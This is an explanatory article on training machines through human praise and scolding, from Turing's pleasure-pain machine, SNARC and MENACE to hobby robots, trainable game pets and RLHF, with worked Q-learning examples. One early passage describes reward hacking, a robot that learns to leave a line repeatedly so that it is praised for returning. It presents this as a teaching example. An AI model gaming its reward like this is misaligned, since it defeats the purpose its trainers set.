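# Teaching robots by reward feedback: learning from human praise and scolding, from early machines and hobby projects to language models

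## What teaching by reward feedback means

Teaching by reward feedback is a way of training a machine without programming it. A person watches the machine act and signals approval or disapproval, and a learning algorithm changes the machine's behaviour so that it earns approval more often. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. That reward is usually computed by another program, but in this method it comes from a person.

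A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A trainer wants a wheeled robot to follow a line of black tape on the floor, and holds two buttons, one for good and one for bad. Brown CS (2016), the blog of Brown University's computer science department, describes a similar interface that non-programmers used to train a virtual dog, with a green button for reward and a red one for punishment.

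The robot's *state* is its situation as its sensors register it. Suppose the sensors register only whether the line is on the left or the right, so there are two states. The robot has two *actions*, steering left and steering right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the trainer wants the policy "steer towards the line". Each button press becomes a *reward*, +1 for good and −1 for bad. A reward that represents a person's approval or disapproval of what a machine has just done is called a *human reward*.

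The robot also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying an action that does not currently look best. Without exploration, a robot praised for one action would repeat it and never find out whether another earns more praise.

The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A reward that comes k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, so at γ = 0.5 a reward one step later counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts a quarter as much. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the robot is a *myopic learner*.

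### The Q-learning update, worked by hand

Q-learning is one of the simplest algorithms that can turn button presses into a policy. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each action the algorithm changes one entry:

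Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the robot's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for that state. The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value expected from the new state, minus the table's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the algorithm corrects in each update.

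Let α and γ both be 0.5, and let all four entries start at zero. Steering towards the line carries the robot across it, so the line ends up on the robot's other side, while steering away leaves it on the same side.

| Signal | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Calculation | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line left | steer right | −1 | line left | 0 + 0.5 (−1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0) | −0.5 |
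| 2 | line left | steer left | +1 | line right | 0 + 0.5 (1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | line right | steer left | −1 | line right | 0 + 0.5 (−1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0) | −0.5 |
| 4 | line right | steer right | +1 | line left | 0 + 0.5 (1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0) | 0.625 |
| 5 | line left | steer left | +1 | line right | 0.5 + 0.5 (1 + 0.5 × 0.625 − 0.5) | 0.906 |

The second and fourth signals are presses of the same button, but the fourth changes its entry more because the robot lands in a state that already has an entry of 0.5, and half of that value is credited to the action that led there. After four signals, the larger entry in each state is for steering towards the line, so a robot that always picks the action with the larger entry will follow the line, weaving across it. The fifth signal only strengthens this preference.

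A myopic learner (γ = 0) would end with the same policy here, because the last two entries become 0.5 and 0.75 and the ordering is unchanged. The discount factor matters when the robot can earn the same praise repeatedly. This would happen if we added a third state, "on the line", and the trainer praised the robot each time it returned to the line but stayed silent when it left. With γ = 0.9, leaving and returning over and over is worth about 4.7 to a robot on the line, while staying there, which earns no praise, is worth nothing. The robot therefore learns to leave, whereas a myopic robot would expect zero either way and have no reason to leave.

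MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). These cycles are a simple case of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They are also one reason to treat a button press as a comment on behaviour ("that was good") instead of a quantity to accumulate.

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give a second reason. A person watching a machine play checkers may scold it for a move that loses no piece yet, because the person can see where the move leads. If trainers judge actions by their long-term consequences, their feedback already takes the future into account, and the machine can be myopic, considering only the immediate feedback it expects. Systems that learn a model of the trainer's approval rely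 on this assumption. If trainers instead react only to what they have just seen, a myopic machine may never learn to accept a scolding now for something better later.

### Punishment, negative reinforcement and shaping

Pressing the bad button is punishment, not "negative reinforcement", as psychologists use the terms. The *reinforcement* entry in the glossary of neurotoxicology terms from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines reinforcement as using a stimulus to make a behaviour more likely. Positive reinforcement adds something desirable, while negative reinforcement removes or withholds something unpleasant. A stimulus that makes a behaviour less likely is punishment. To use negative reinforcement, the trainer would have to sound a buzzer, worth −1 at every step, and switch it off when the robot turned towards the line.

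Writers on robots do not always follow this usage. Knox and colleagues call every human signal "reinforcement" to distinguish it from the reward built into a task. When they write of trainers who "negatively reinforce" a decline in performance, they mean scolding.

*Shaping* also has two meanings. To an animal trainer, it means rewarding successively closer approximations of the wanted behaviour. A dog might first earn a treat for approaching a wall, and later only for touching it. In reinforcement learning, the word often has the narrower meaning of adding hints to a reward that the task already provides. The animal trainer's meaning fits a person teaching with two buttons.

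### Few signals, and noisy ones

The line-following robot needed four signals because its table had four entries and it tried each of them once. With ten states and five steering angles, the table would have fifty entries, and a learner that could not generalise from one entry to its neighbours would need at least fifty signals. *Sample efficiency* describes how few signals or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Knox and colleagues point out that learners starting from nothing often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials. A robot that acts ten times a second takes a thousand seconds to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is. It collects them even more slowly when a person has to judge each one.

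The signals are also imperfect. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) distinguishes human feedback from an ordinary programmed reward by its inconsistency and sub-optimality. *Feedback noise* is any way in which human reward fails to be correct or prompt. The table of signals above shows how each kind causes harm.

Trainer error is the mildest problem in this example. If the trainer presses bad by mistake at the fifth signal, the entry for steering left falls to −0.09 instead of rising to 0.91. The robot still steers left, because the entry for steering right is lower, at −0.5.

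Delay is worse, because the algorithm can credit praise to the wrong action. If the praise for the second action arrives after the third, which was steering left with the line on the right, the algorithm raises the entry for the third action to 0.5, and so teaches the robot to turn away from the line. Deciding which earlier action a reward was for is called *credit assignment*. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that makes 30 decisions a second makes 6 to 24 in that time.

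A trainer's silence is ambiguous. Plain Q-learning treats a step without a press as a reward of zero and updates anyway. After the fifth signal, the line is on the right. If the robot correctly steers right and the trainer stays silent, the entry for that action drops from 0.625 to 0.539, as if the trainer had mildly disapproved. The algorithms of Knox and colleagues and of MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the learner unchanged when there is no signal. This is safer, but it ignores anything the trainer meant by staying silent.

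Drift is a change in the trainer's standard. The dog trainer who stops rewarding the dog for approaching the wall is teaching well, but a learner designed for a fixed reward receives contradictory data about the same action. Some of the variation treated as noise is therefore good teaching, and averaging it out would lose information.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that having a person reward each action directly is usually impractical. It takes too much effort, the learner must wait for the feedback, and people find it hard to give consistent numerical rewards.

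### What other kinds of signal carry

A trainer can communicate with a machine in other ways, and the differences are clearest if the robot can choose from ten steering angles instead of two.

| Signal | Example | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward | A person presses bad after a hard right turn | This angle displeased the person; any of the other nine might be better |
| Coded reward | A light sensor finds no tape, and a program returns −1 | The measured condition failed, whether or not a person would mind |
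| Demonstration | A person steers the robot along the line | Which angle the person chose in each state the drive passed through |
| Correction | A person turns the robot's wheels from hard right to slight left | An angle better than the robot's own, in a state the robot reached by itself |
| Preference comparison | A person watches two runs and picks the first | The order of the two runs, but not whether either was good |

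A *coded reward* is a number that a program computes from sensors or a score, with no person judging. The program can supply it promptly and consistently for as long as training runs, but the reward's quality depends on how well the programmer specified the task. Q-learning handles coded and human rewards the same way because its update does not depend on where r came from.

Demonstration gives the machine far more information per second of the trainer's time than reward feedback does. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes it as a reference of optimal behaviour for the machine to imitate. Knox and colleagues cite ALVINN, a self-driving car whose neural network learned to steer from recordings of the camera view and wheel position while a person drove. But demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Some robots have too many joints to control with a joystick, and few people can fly a helicopter,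 though many could tell a smooth flight from a bad one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and that machines struggle to outperform the people they imitate.

A correction responds to what the machine itself did. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes it as feedback that refers directly to an observed instance. The trainer can therefore concentrate on situations where the robot goes wrong, which a skilled demonstrator may never enter. But the trainer must know a better action to correct the robot, which isn't necessary when pressing the bad button.

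A *preference comparison* is the easiest feedback for a person to give. Kaufmann and colleagues find comparisons generally easier to supply than ratings, partly because the second run gives the person an explicit standard to judge against. A person scoring a single run must remember the standard, and it can drift. But each comparison conveys little information. If the first run was better, the learner must still work out which of its many turns made it so, and with few answers it can easily settle on the wrong one.

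### A robot trained "like a dog"

News reports do not always distinguish rewards given by a person from rewards calculated by code. Freethink's *If you train robots like dogs, they learn faster* covered a robot arm at Johns Hopkins University that had learned to stack blocks, and compared its training to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. A reader could reasonably think that a researcher watched the arm and awarded it points.

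In the experiments in *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019), a program scored the robot's actions without a person's judgment. A sensor in the gripper detected whether a grasp had succeeded. A push counted as successful if the objects moved, and a placement if the stack grew taller. A successful grasp or placement earned 1 and a successful push 0.1. One version of the reward multiplied this by the finished fraction of the stack, so placing the second block of a four-block stack earned 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. A footnote mentions human supervision as one possible source of the success signal, but the experiments relied on automatic checks.

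Dog training inspired the reward schedule. Hundt and colleagues describe a trainer who rewards partial compliance but snatches the treat away when the dog lunges for it, so that the lunge earns nothing. Their program likewise gave zero reward for an action that undid earlier progress, such as toppling the stack. Freethink reported that the robot "lost points" for this, but that would be punishment, which the design deliberately avoided.

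The simulated stacking runs lasted 20,000 actions. A person pressing a button once every two seconds would need about eleven hours to judge them all, so the robot's learning speed in these runs doesn't show how fast a machine can learn from a human trainer.

### Two senses of RLHF

"Reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, it covers any method in which human feedback defines the reinforcement learner's goal. Kaufmann and colleagues use this as their general definition and count scores, comparisons, corrections and natural language as feedback. This definition includes the robot with the two-button trainer but not the Johns Hopkins arm.

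The strict sense requires a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would judge a behaviour. Developers first fit this model to a collection of human judgements, usually comparisons, then train a policy to score well on its predictions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat such a model of human preferences, standing in for the reward function, as a core part of the process. The line-following robot has no reward model. Each press changes its table once, whereas a reward model can keep scoring new behaviour after the person stops giving feedback.

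Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that "RLHF" has colloquially become synonymous with several overlapping approaches. People often apply the term to methods that adjust a language model directly on preference data, without building a separate reward model. These methods learn from human judgements, but they fall outside the strict sense of the term.

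## The first machines taught by reward and punishment, 1948 to 1962

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing designed a machine with one input for pleasure and another for pain. He described it in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Turing worked through his machine on paper because the only electronic stored-program computer at the time was a tiny pilot version of the Manchester Mark 1 (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996, *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*). The report did not appear in a book until 1968, and it drew little discussion even then.

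### Turing's pleasure-pain machine

Turing called the design a P-type machine. It is a modified version of the Turing machine, the abstract computer he had defined in the 1930s. A Turing machine follows a table that lists, for each internal state, what the machine does and which state it enters next. Normally the designer completes this table in advance, but in a P-type machine much of it starts blank. The machine fills the blanks at random, then keeps or discards these entries depending on the trainer's signals.

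Copeland and Proudfoot explain the procedure with a version that has five states and two outward actions, A and B. Each state has a fixed action and a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines the next state. From state n, a 0 leads to state 2n and a 1 to state 2n + 1. If the result is more than five, the machine divides by five and takes the remainder. A control symbol can be definite, tentative or undefined.

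Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B, and its definite 0 leads to state 4. There it performs A but finds no control symbol, so it picks one at random, say 0, and writes it tentatively. This leads to state 3, because twice four is eight, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In state 3 it performs B, and a tentative 1 from earlier leads back to state 2. The machine now repeats B, A, B until the trainer intervenes.

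| State | Action | Symbol at the start | Symbol after the guess | If pleasure follows | If pain follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | B | definite 0 | definite 0 | definite 0 | definite 0 |
| 3 | B | tentative 1 | tentative 1 | definite 1 | undefined |
| 4 | A | undefined | tentative 0 | definite 0 | undefined |
| 5 | B | definite 1 | definite 1 | definite 1 | definite 1 |

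Pleasure makes all tentative entries permanent and pain erases them all, even if only one of them led to the signal. If only the guess in state 4 was bad, pain also erases the entry in state 3, and the machine has to guess both again. A mistaken pleasure signal does more damage, because no later signal can change a permanent entry. In Q-learning, by contrast, later signals can undo the effect of a mistaken one.

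Turing thought he could probably train a P-type machine to be a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions, but that this would not be easy. He succeeded on paper when he added a tape as external memory, but the result did not satisfy him because he had hoped to find training procedures that resembled the way people teach a child. Two years later, he wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that he had taught one such machine "a few things", but by a method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

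He also found the work on paper too laborious, and in the 1948 report he suggested automating most of the teaching with a coded reward. Once computers were available, a person could program a fixed "teaching policy" alongside the learner, let the two run together for a long time, and then step in like an "inspector of schools" to check on progress.

In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, Rouly reports an experiment of that kind from 2000. Simulated mice with P-type controllers had to find food. They received a pleasure signal whenever they satisfied a drive such as hunger, so no person judged them. Most of the 255 mice failed to learn to survive. The average mouse lasted 2,870 movements, but three had reached about 20,000 when Rouly stopped them for lack of time. These three had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring, which was enough to survive in this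 enclosure.

### How much a teacher can convey with two signals

In a 1950 paper, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that writing a program to simulate an adult mind directly might take sixty workers fifty years. Rewards and punishments would be part of the education, and he defined them without assuming that the machine feels anything. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur.

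He then pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A signal with two possible values can at best halve the number of possibilities the pupil still has to consider, which amounts to one *bit* of information.

Suppose a machine must choose among four actions in each of eight situations, and only one action is right in each. There are 4⁸ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible policies, so identifying the right one takes 16 bits and, by Turing's count, at least 16 signals.

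Even a perfect trainer will usually need more than 16 signals. To need only 16, the machine would have to ask questions that split the possibilities in half, such as "is the right action one of these two?", and a trainer who judges single actions cannot answer those. If the machine tries actions one at a time and never repeats a rejected one, it needs one signal a quarter of the time, two signals a quarter of the time, and three the rest of the time, because the third signal also shows whether the fourth action is right. That averages 2.25 signals per situation, or 18 for the whole task. The gap grows quickly with more actions. Choosing one action out of a hundred takes under 7 bits, but trying them one by one takes about 50 signals on average.

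Turing's example was a child learning to recite "Casabianca", a poem by Felicia Hemans, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. The child, he wrote, would end up "very sore indeed". For a rough calculation, suppose the child guesses one character at a time from 26 letters and a space. Guessing blindly, the child would take an average of 13 blows per character, or about 430 for the first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", which has 33 characters including spaces. Even if each question halved the possibilities perfectly, the child would need about 157 questions for that line and would take a blow for roughly half of them.

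A pupil may need fewer rewards and punishments than this limit implies, for two reasons. It may learn something from the teacher's silence, which Turing did not count, and if it starts with some knowledge, it has fewer possibilities to rule out. If the designer of the eight-situation machine builds in the knowledge that the situations fall into two groups, each with a single right action, only 16 policies remain and four bits are enough. A trainer who makes mistakes, however, conveys less than one bit per signal.

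As a remedy, Turing proposed a second, "unemotional" channel. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, then teach mostly by giving orders. An order that names one of four actions carries two bits, so eight orders would specify the whole policy in the example above, with no trial and error.

He also sketched how a machine with built-in logic might obey. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said it. It also stores as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it establishes the instruction to do its homework, and it is built to act on established instructions. He did not explain how a machine would come to understand ordinary English, which is why he suggested a symbolic language.

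### Approval typed into a computer

Anthony Oettinger, a recent Harvard graduate spending a year at Cambridge, read Turing's paper in October 1951 and wrote two learning programs for the EDSAC, the university's computer (Mendon-Plasek, 2023, *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*). He published them in *Programming a digital computer to learn* (1952).

One of the two programs learned from a person's approval. The person entered a number, the program answered with another, and the person then entered a third number as a reward, expressing approval or disapproval of the answer. Oettinger added random fluctuations, which gave the program a form of exploration. He also made its habits slowly decay without reinforcement, so it could unlearn a response, unlike a P-type machine, which keeps a definite entry forever. But it could also lose a good habit if the trainer stopped reinforcing it.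 Oettinger had hoped for better results, and called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic".

Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London, described a similar program in a 1953 textbook, apparently borrowing from Oettinger without credit. They compared the method to training a dog. Their program printed random digits at first, and the Booths argued that encouragement and punishment could teach it to print π. The trainer could be a human operator or a mathematical function. But a function that can mark digits of π right or wrong must already compute them. A person's judgement is more useful for tasks where nobody can write such a function.

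### SNARC and its memory of the last few seconds

While Oettinger used a general-purpose computer, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built learning into hardware. Both were graduate students at Princeton, and Minsky later became a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky recalled designing a learning machine based on the ideas of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied how rewards change animal behaviour. The psychologist George Miller obtained a few thousand dollars from the US Air Force, and Minsky and Edmonds built the machine, called SNARC (stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator), in the summer of 1951.

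SNARC had 40 artificial neurons and was about as big as a grand piano. Minsky explained one of these neurons on camera in 2011, in Web of Stories' *Show and tell*. A volume knob set the probability that the neuron would pass on a signal, from zero at the lowest setting to one at the highest. If the signal got through, it charged a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and the charge then drained through a resistor over a few seconds.

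When the machine did something its operator liked, the operator pressed a button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected each knob to the chain only if that unit's capacitor, which served as its short-term memory, still held charge. The chain therefore turned only the knobs of units that had fired recently, and turned them further the more recently they had fired. This made those units more likely to pass on a signal next time, so the knob's position served as the unit's long-term memory.

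The capacitor solves the credit assignment problem over short delays. Suppose its charge falls to 37 per cent of its value every two seconds, and each knob turns in proportion to the charge. If three units fire half a second, two seconds and six seconds before the operator presses the button, their capacitors hold 78, 37 and 5 per cent of a full charge, so nearly all the credit goes to the first two. If the operator reacts 0.8 seconds late, at the slow end of the usual range, the right unit's capacitor still holds 67 per cent of its charge. Researchers in reinforcement learning later called such a fading record of recent activity an *eligibility trace*.

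The trace is only a good guess at which unit was responsible for the reward. A unit that fired by chance between the good action and the button press gets more credit than the responsible unit. Extra rewards should correct this, because the responsible unit fires every time while the units that fire by chance vary. If the decisive choice came a minute before the reward, every capacitor that recorded it has already drained.

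Minsky recalled that the machine learned to run a maze, slowly, and that it "learnt some things" but could not learn others. He remembered copying a maze built by the engineer Claude Shannon, but The Scientist reported in 2019 that it is unclear how he and Edmonds connected the machine to the maze, and that they may have watched lights showing a signal's path through the network. The magazine also reported that the reward could come from an outside circuit as well as from the button, so it is unclear how much of the maze learning depended on human reward.

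After a few experiments, Minsky decided the theory behind the machine was not good enough. According to The Scientist, he felt neural networks were too limited because they had no sense of expectation. SNARC could strengthen a choice that had just worked, but it could not predict the result of a choice it had not tried.

### Conditioned reflexes

Other machines of the period also learned from signals sent by a person, but on a different principle. The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter designed CORA, the "Conditioned Reflex Analogue", and Bunny Warren built it at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, according to Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953*. CORA imitated the experiments of Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at the sound of a bell after repeatedly hearing it just before food.

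Walter described fitting a learning circuit of this kind to one of his "tortoises", small wheeled robots that steered towards light and backed away from obstacles. He blew a police whistle and kicked the robot. After about a dozen repetitions, the whistle alone made it swerve as if it had hit an obstacle.

The kick followed the whistle whatever the tortoise was doing, so Walter was not punishing it for a wrong action. The robot learned that the whistle predicts the kick, a process psychologists call classical or Pavlovian conditioning. In reward training, which they call instrumental or operant conditioning, the signal depends on the machine's own action, and the machine learns which action to choose. A Pavlovian machine can attach a response it already has to a new trigger, but it cannot learn from approval which of several responses a person wants.

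*A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned* (Cautela and Mikaelian, 1963) describes a three-wheeled device with a button and a self-adjusting resistor much like SNARC's. Pressing this button simply made the device move, whereas SNARC's button registered that the operator liked what had just happened. If a light shone during a press, the device lowered a resistance, and after enough pairings the light alone could drive the motor. Each flash without a press then raised the resistance by a fifth of the amount a pairing had lowered it, so a response that took five pairings to build took 25 unaccompanied flashes to extinguish.

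### Matchboxes and beads

The next machine, MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), needed no electricity. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built it from matchboxes and coloured beads. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counts 287 boxes, one for each position the machine could face, treating rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each colour of bead stood for a move to a particular square.

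To make the machine's move, a person found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front caught one bead, and its colour determined the move. The person left each used box open until the game ended, which kept an exact record of the machine's moves. The person then added three beads of the chosen colour to each open box after a win, added one after a draw, or removed the chosen bead after a loss.

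Michie reasoned that later moves are usually more responsible for the outcome, so later boxes should change faster. He gave them fewer beads, so that adding or removing one would change the odds more. Boxes for the machine's opening move started with four beads of each colour, those for its second move with three, those for its third with two, and those for its fourth with one. An opening box has three distinct moves and so 12 beads, while a box for the fourth move can have three moves and only three beads. Each move starts with a one-in-three chance in both boxes.

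| Result of the game | Chance of repeating the opening move | Chance of repeating the fourth move |
|---|---|---|
| Win, three beads added | 47% | 67% |
| Draw, one bead added | 38% | 50% |
| Loss, one bead removed | 27% | 0% |

SNARC's capacitors assigned credit by how many seconds had passed, while MENACE's beads assigned it by position in the game, so a player could think for an hour between moves without affecting what MENACE learned.

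Martin Gardner (1962) brought the idea to a wide public in *Scientific American*. *How to build a game-learning machine* reports that Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. The machine was drawing consistently after the twentieth game, so Michie tried unsound lines of play to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to counter them, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

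Michie also simulated the system on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game a second. Against an opponent that moved at random, the simulated learner improved but never became infallible. Michie attributed this to overly strong reinforcements, which made the program form preferences from too few games and never quite reverse them. He then changed the program to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. A draw earned a reward if the program had mostly been losing and a punishment if it had mostly been winning. An animal trainer does something similar by expecting more as the animal improves, but Michie's program used a formula to raise the standard.

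Few readers would fill 300 matchboxes, so Gardner invented hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board. The machine that learned to play it, HER (Hexapawn Educable Robot), needed only 24 boxes, and sweets could replace the beads. Each box held one bead for every legal move. The reader changed nothing after HER won and removed only the bead for its last move after it lost. If HER reached an empty box, it resigned, and the reader removed the bead for its previous move. In Gardner's example, HER played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost.

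HER needed so few punishments because it was never punished for a sound move. If HER loses, its opponent had a winning reply to HER's last move, so that move was a mistake. If a box is empty, every move from that position loses, so the move that led there was a mistake too. Bad moves are therefore punished one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the game. Gardner noted that better players teach the machine faster, since they expose its errors sooner.

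In both matchbox machines a person delivers every reward, but the result of the game determines what it is. This makes the reward much closer to one coded in a program than to human feedback. Someone who removed a bead because a move looked foolish would be teaching by opinion. In HER, a single misjudgement of this kind could remove a sound move permanently, because the rules never put a bead back.

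## Home-built robots and trainable pets, 1976 to 2002

In the mid-1970s, cheap logic chips, and soon microcomputers, let hobbyists build robots at home from instructions in a book. Twenty years later, software and toy companies were selling artificial pets that owners could praise and scold. People spoke of "training" both kinds of machine, but only some of them learned, and fewer learned from a person's approval.

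### Rodney, the "self-programming" robot

Heiserman (1976), in *Build your own working robot*, showed hobbyists how to make Buster, a wheeled robot that ran on simple logic circuits. *Build Your Working Robot (1976)*, a web page about the book, lists its abilities as following lines, avoiding obstacles and basic recharging. The builder wired in each response, so Buster did not learn these abilities or improve at them with practice.

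Rodney, the robot in Heiserman's 1979 book *How to Build Your Own Self-Programming Robot*, could learn. Heiserman sorted robots into three classes of intelligence, summarised by Ferrari (1999) in *Robot intelligence*, a post to a hobbyists' newsgroup. An Alpha robot has no memory and responds only to current conditions. A Beta robot starts out the same way but remembers its responses and reuses them when similar conditions return, so habits gradually replace random behaviour. A Gamma robot also applies what it remembers to new situations. The SourceForge project *rodneyspr*, registered in 2013 to rebuild Rodney on modern hardware, planned a separate program for each class.

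To see what each level adds, suppose a robot has six possible movements and gets stuck in four kinds of situation, ten times each. In each situation, only one movement will free it.

| Class | Rule when stuck | Average number of tries in all |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Pick movements at random until one works | 240 |
| Beta | Repeat the movement that worked here before; if there is none, act as Alpha | 60 |
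| Gamma | As Beta, but in a new situation first try a movement that worked elsewhere | 45 if one movement works everywhere, 63 if the borrowed movement always fails |

A random search takes six tries on average. The Alpha robot searches at random every time, while the Beta robot does so once per situation and then needs one try. Gamma's guess is worth making because it saves 15 tries when it is right and adds only three when it is wrong.

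Rodney's own sensors, not its owner, probably determined whether a movement had "worked". Heiserman defined the Beta class by past encounters with the environment, and if a person controlled a machine directly or indirectly, he called it a "parabot" rather than a robot.

RobotShop's *MBX-1 (Mammalian Brain Experiment #1)* describes a later hobby robot based on his book. The robot has six movements, bumper switches, and an infrared detector that gives four readings: clear, obstacle on the left, obstacle on the right, or obstacles on both sides. When a bumper hits something, the program stores the current movement and reading in a "pain memory". If the same pair comes up again, the program picks another movement before the robot crashes. The builder hoped to add pleasure and pain buttons later, which suggests that the original design had none. Rodney and MBX-1 both learned from what this report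 calls coded reward.

MBX-1's memory holds only 24 pairs, so it can learn quickly, but one crash is enough to rule out a movement. If the infrared detector misses a chair leg, the robot stores "forward, all clear" as painful and then avoids driving forward in open space. Another hobbyist on the forum suggested lowering a movement's probability a little after each failure instead, and warned that a robot that adjusts too fast may misread its surroundings. A third noted that the method would not work with more detailed vision. If each pixel counts as a sensor, even a black-and-white camera with ten pixels a side can register about 10³⁰ different situations.

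### Hobby robots whose owners programmed them

Tod Loofbourrow was about twelve when he built Mike, a three-wheeled robot with a car battery and a small KIM-1 computer. In Loofbourrow's *How to Build a Computer Controlled Robot*, Mike develops in three stages. At first the owner drives it with a joystick. Then it gets ultrasonic and contact sensors and finds its own way around a room. A table in the computer's memory lists a movement for each sensor, so when Mike's front hits something, it backs up, turns right and goes on. The owner can change this table, but Mike does not update it from experience.

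In the third stage, Mike responds to spoken commands. The owner first records each word as a template, and the program compares later sounds with these templates. If a sound is close enough to "left", Mike turns left. This is a simple form of learning from examples, but the owner gives no feedback on what the robot does.

The cover text of Frank DaCosta's *How to Build Your Own Working Robot Pet* (1979) invites readers to "construct and train" a robot whose intelligence and temperament they program. DaCosta began the project because his apartment complex did not allow dogs. His robot navigated by ultrasonic echoes, made sounds to indicate its "moods" and went to a charger when its batteries ran low. He compared its response to spoken commands with a dog's after obedience school, though the robot's owner gave each command its meaning by writing code, while a dog learns from treats and corrections.

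### Creatures: strokes, slaps and simulated chemistry

In the computer game *Creatures* (1996), players raised small furry animals in a simulated world and taught them using a mouse pointer shaped like a hand. Stroking an animal sent it a reward signal, and slapping it sent a punishment signal. The game's designers explained the learning rule in a technical report (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996).

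Each animal has a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons. About 640 of these are "concept" cells, each of which responds to a combination of one to four features, such as "big, green and staring". Another sixteen are "decision" cells, which represent actions such as walking west or activating the object in view. A connection between a concept cell and a decision cell records how suitable that action is when those features are present. The animal performs the action whose cell fires most strongly.

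A stroke or slap changes these connections in three steps:

1. When a concept cell is active and the animal is performing the connected action, the connection becomes sensitive to reward and punishment.
2. The sensitivity then fades, as the charge on SNARC's capacitors did.
3. Reward strengthens the sensitive connections that encourage an action, and punishment strengthens those that inhibit it.

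The game also limits the lasting effect of any single signal. Each connection has a short-term weight, which jumps after a reward or punishment, and a long-term weight, which changes slowly. The two then drift towards each other. Suppose that at every step the short-term weight closes half the gap between them and the long-term weight closes a tenth. A slap that raises an inhibiting short-term weight from 0 to 1 discourages the action immediately, but both weights eventually settle at about 0.17. The lasting effect of a mistaken slap is therefore only a sixth of its immediate effect, though repeated slaps add up.

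The animals also learn from rewards and punishments built into the simulation. It tracks drives such as hunger and pain, and produces a reward when a drive falls and a punishment when one rises. Food rewards only a hungry animal, because a full one has no hunger to reduce, so the animals learn to eat when hungry and not when full. These built-in rewards change the same connections as the player's strokes and slaps, so slapping an animal for eating works against the reward from its falling hunger.

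About 128 sensory inputs give roughly 11 million possible combinations of one to four features, far too many for 640 cells. Cells are therefore assigned to combinations as they occur, and freed if reinforcement does not keep those combinations in use. An animal can also apply what it has learned about some features to a new object that has them. If it has had bad experiences with staring eyes and with big green things, it has reason to avoid a big green thing with staring eyes. This is a version of Heiserman's Gamma level, and it means the player needs to give fewer slaps.

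Grand and colleagues wrote their report before the game went on sale. They called the project engineering rather than science and said "Sales figures will be our results". The animals did "appear to learn", and some seemed to cooperate over a ball or chase one another out of unrequited love, but the designers could not tell how much of this observers were reading into the behavior. They also called the brain model unambitious. The report describes a mechanism that can learn from an owner's approval, but it does not measure how well the mechanism learns.

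### Black & White: working out what the slap was for

In *Black & White* (Lionhead Studios, 2001), the player is a god who raises a giant animal and strokes or slaps it with an on-screen hand. Richard Evans, who programmed the animal's AI, described its learning in "Varieties of Learning", a chapter in the 2002 book *AI Game Programming Wisdom*. The animal has a fixed set of desires, such as hunger. Feedback can change how strongly different conditions arouse a desire and which objects the animal considers suitable for satisfying it.

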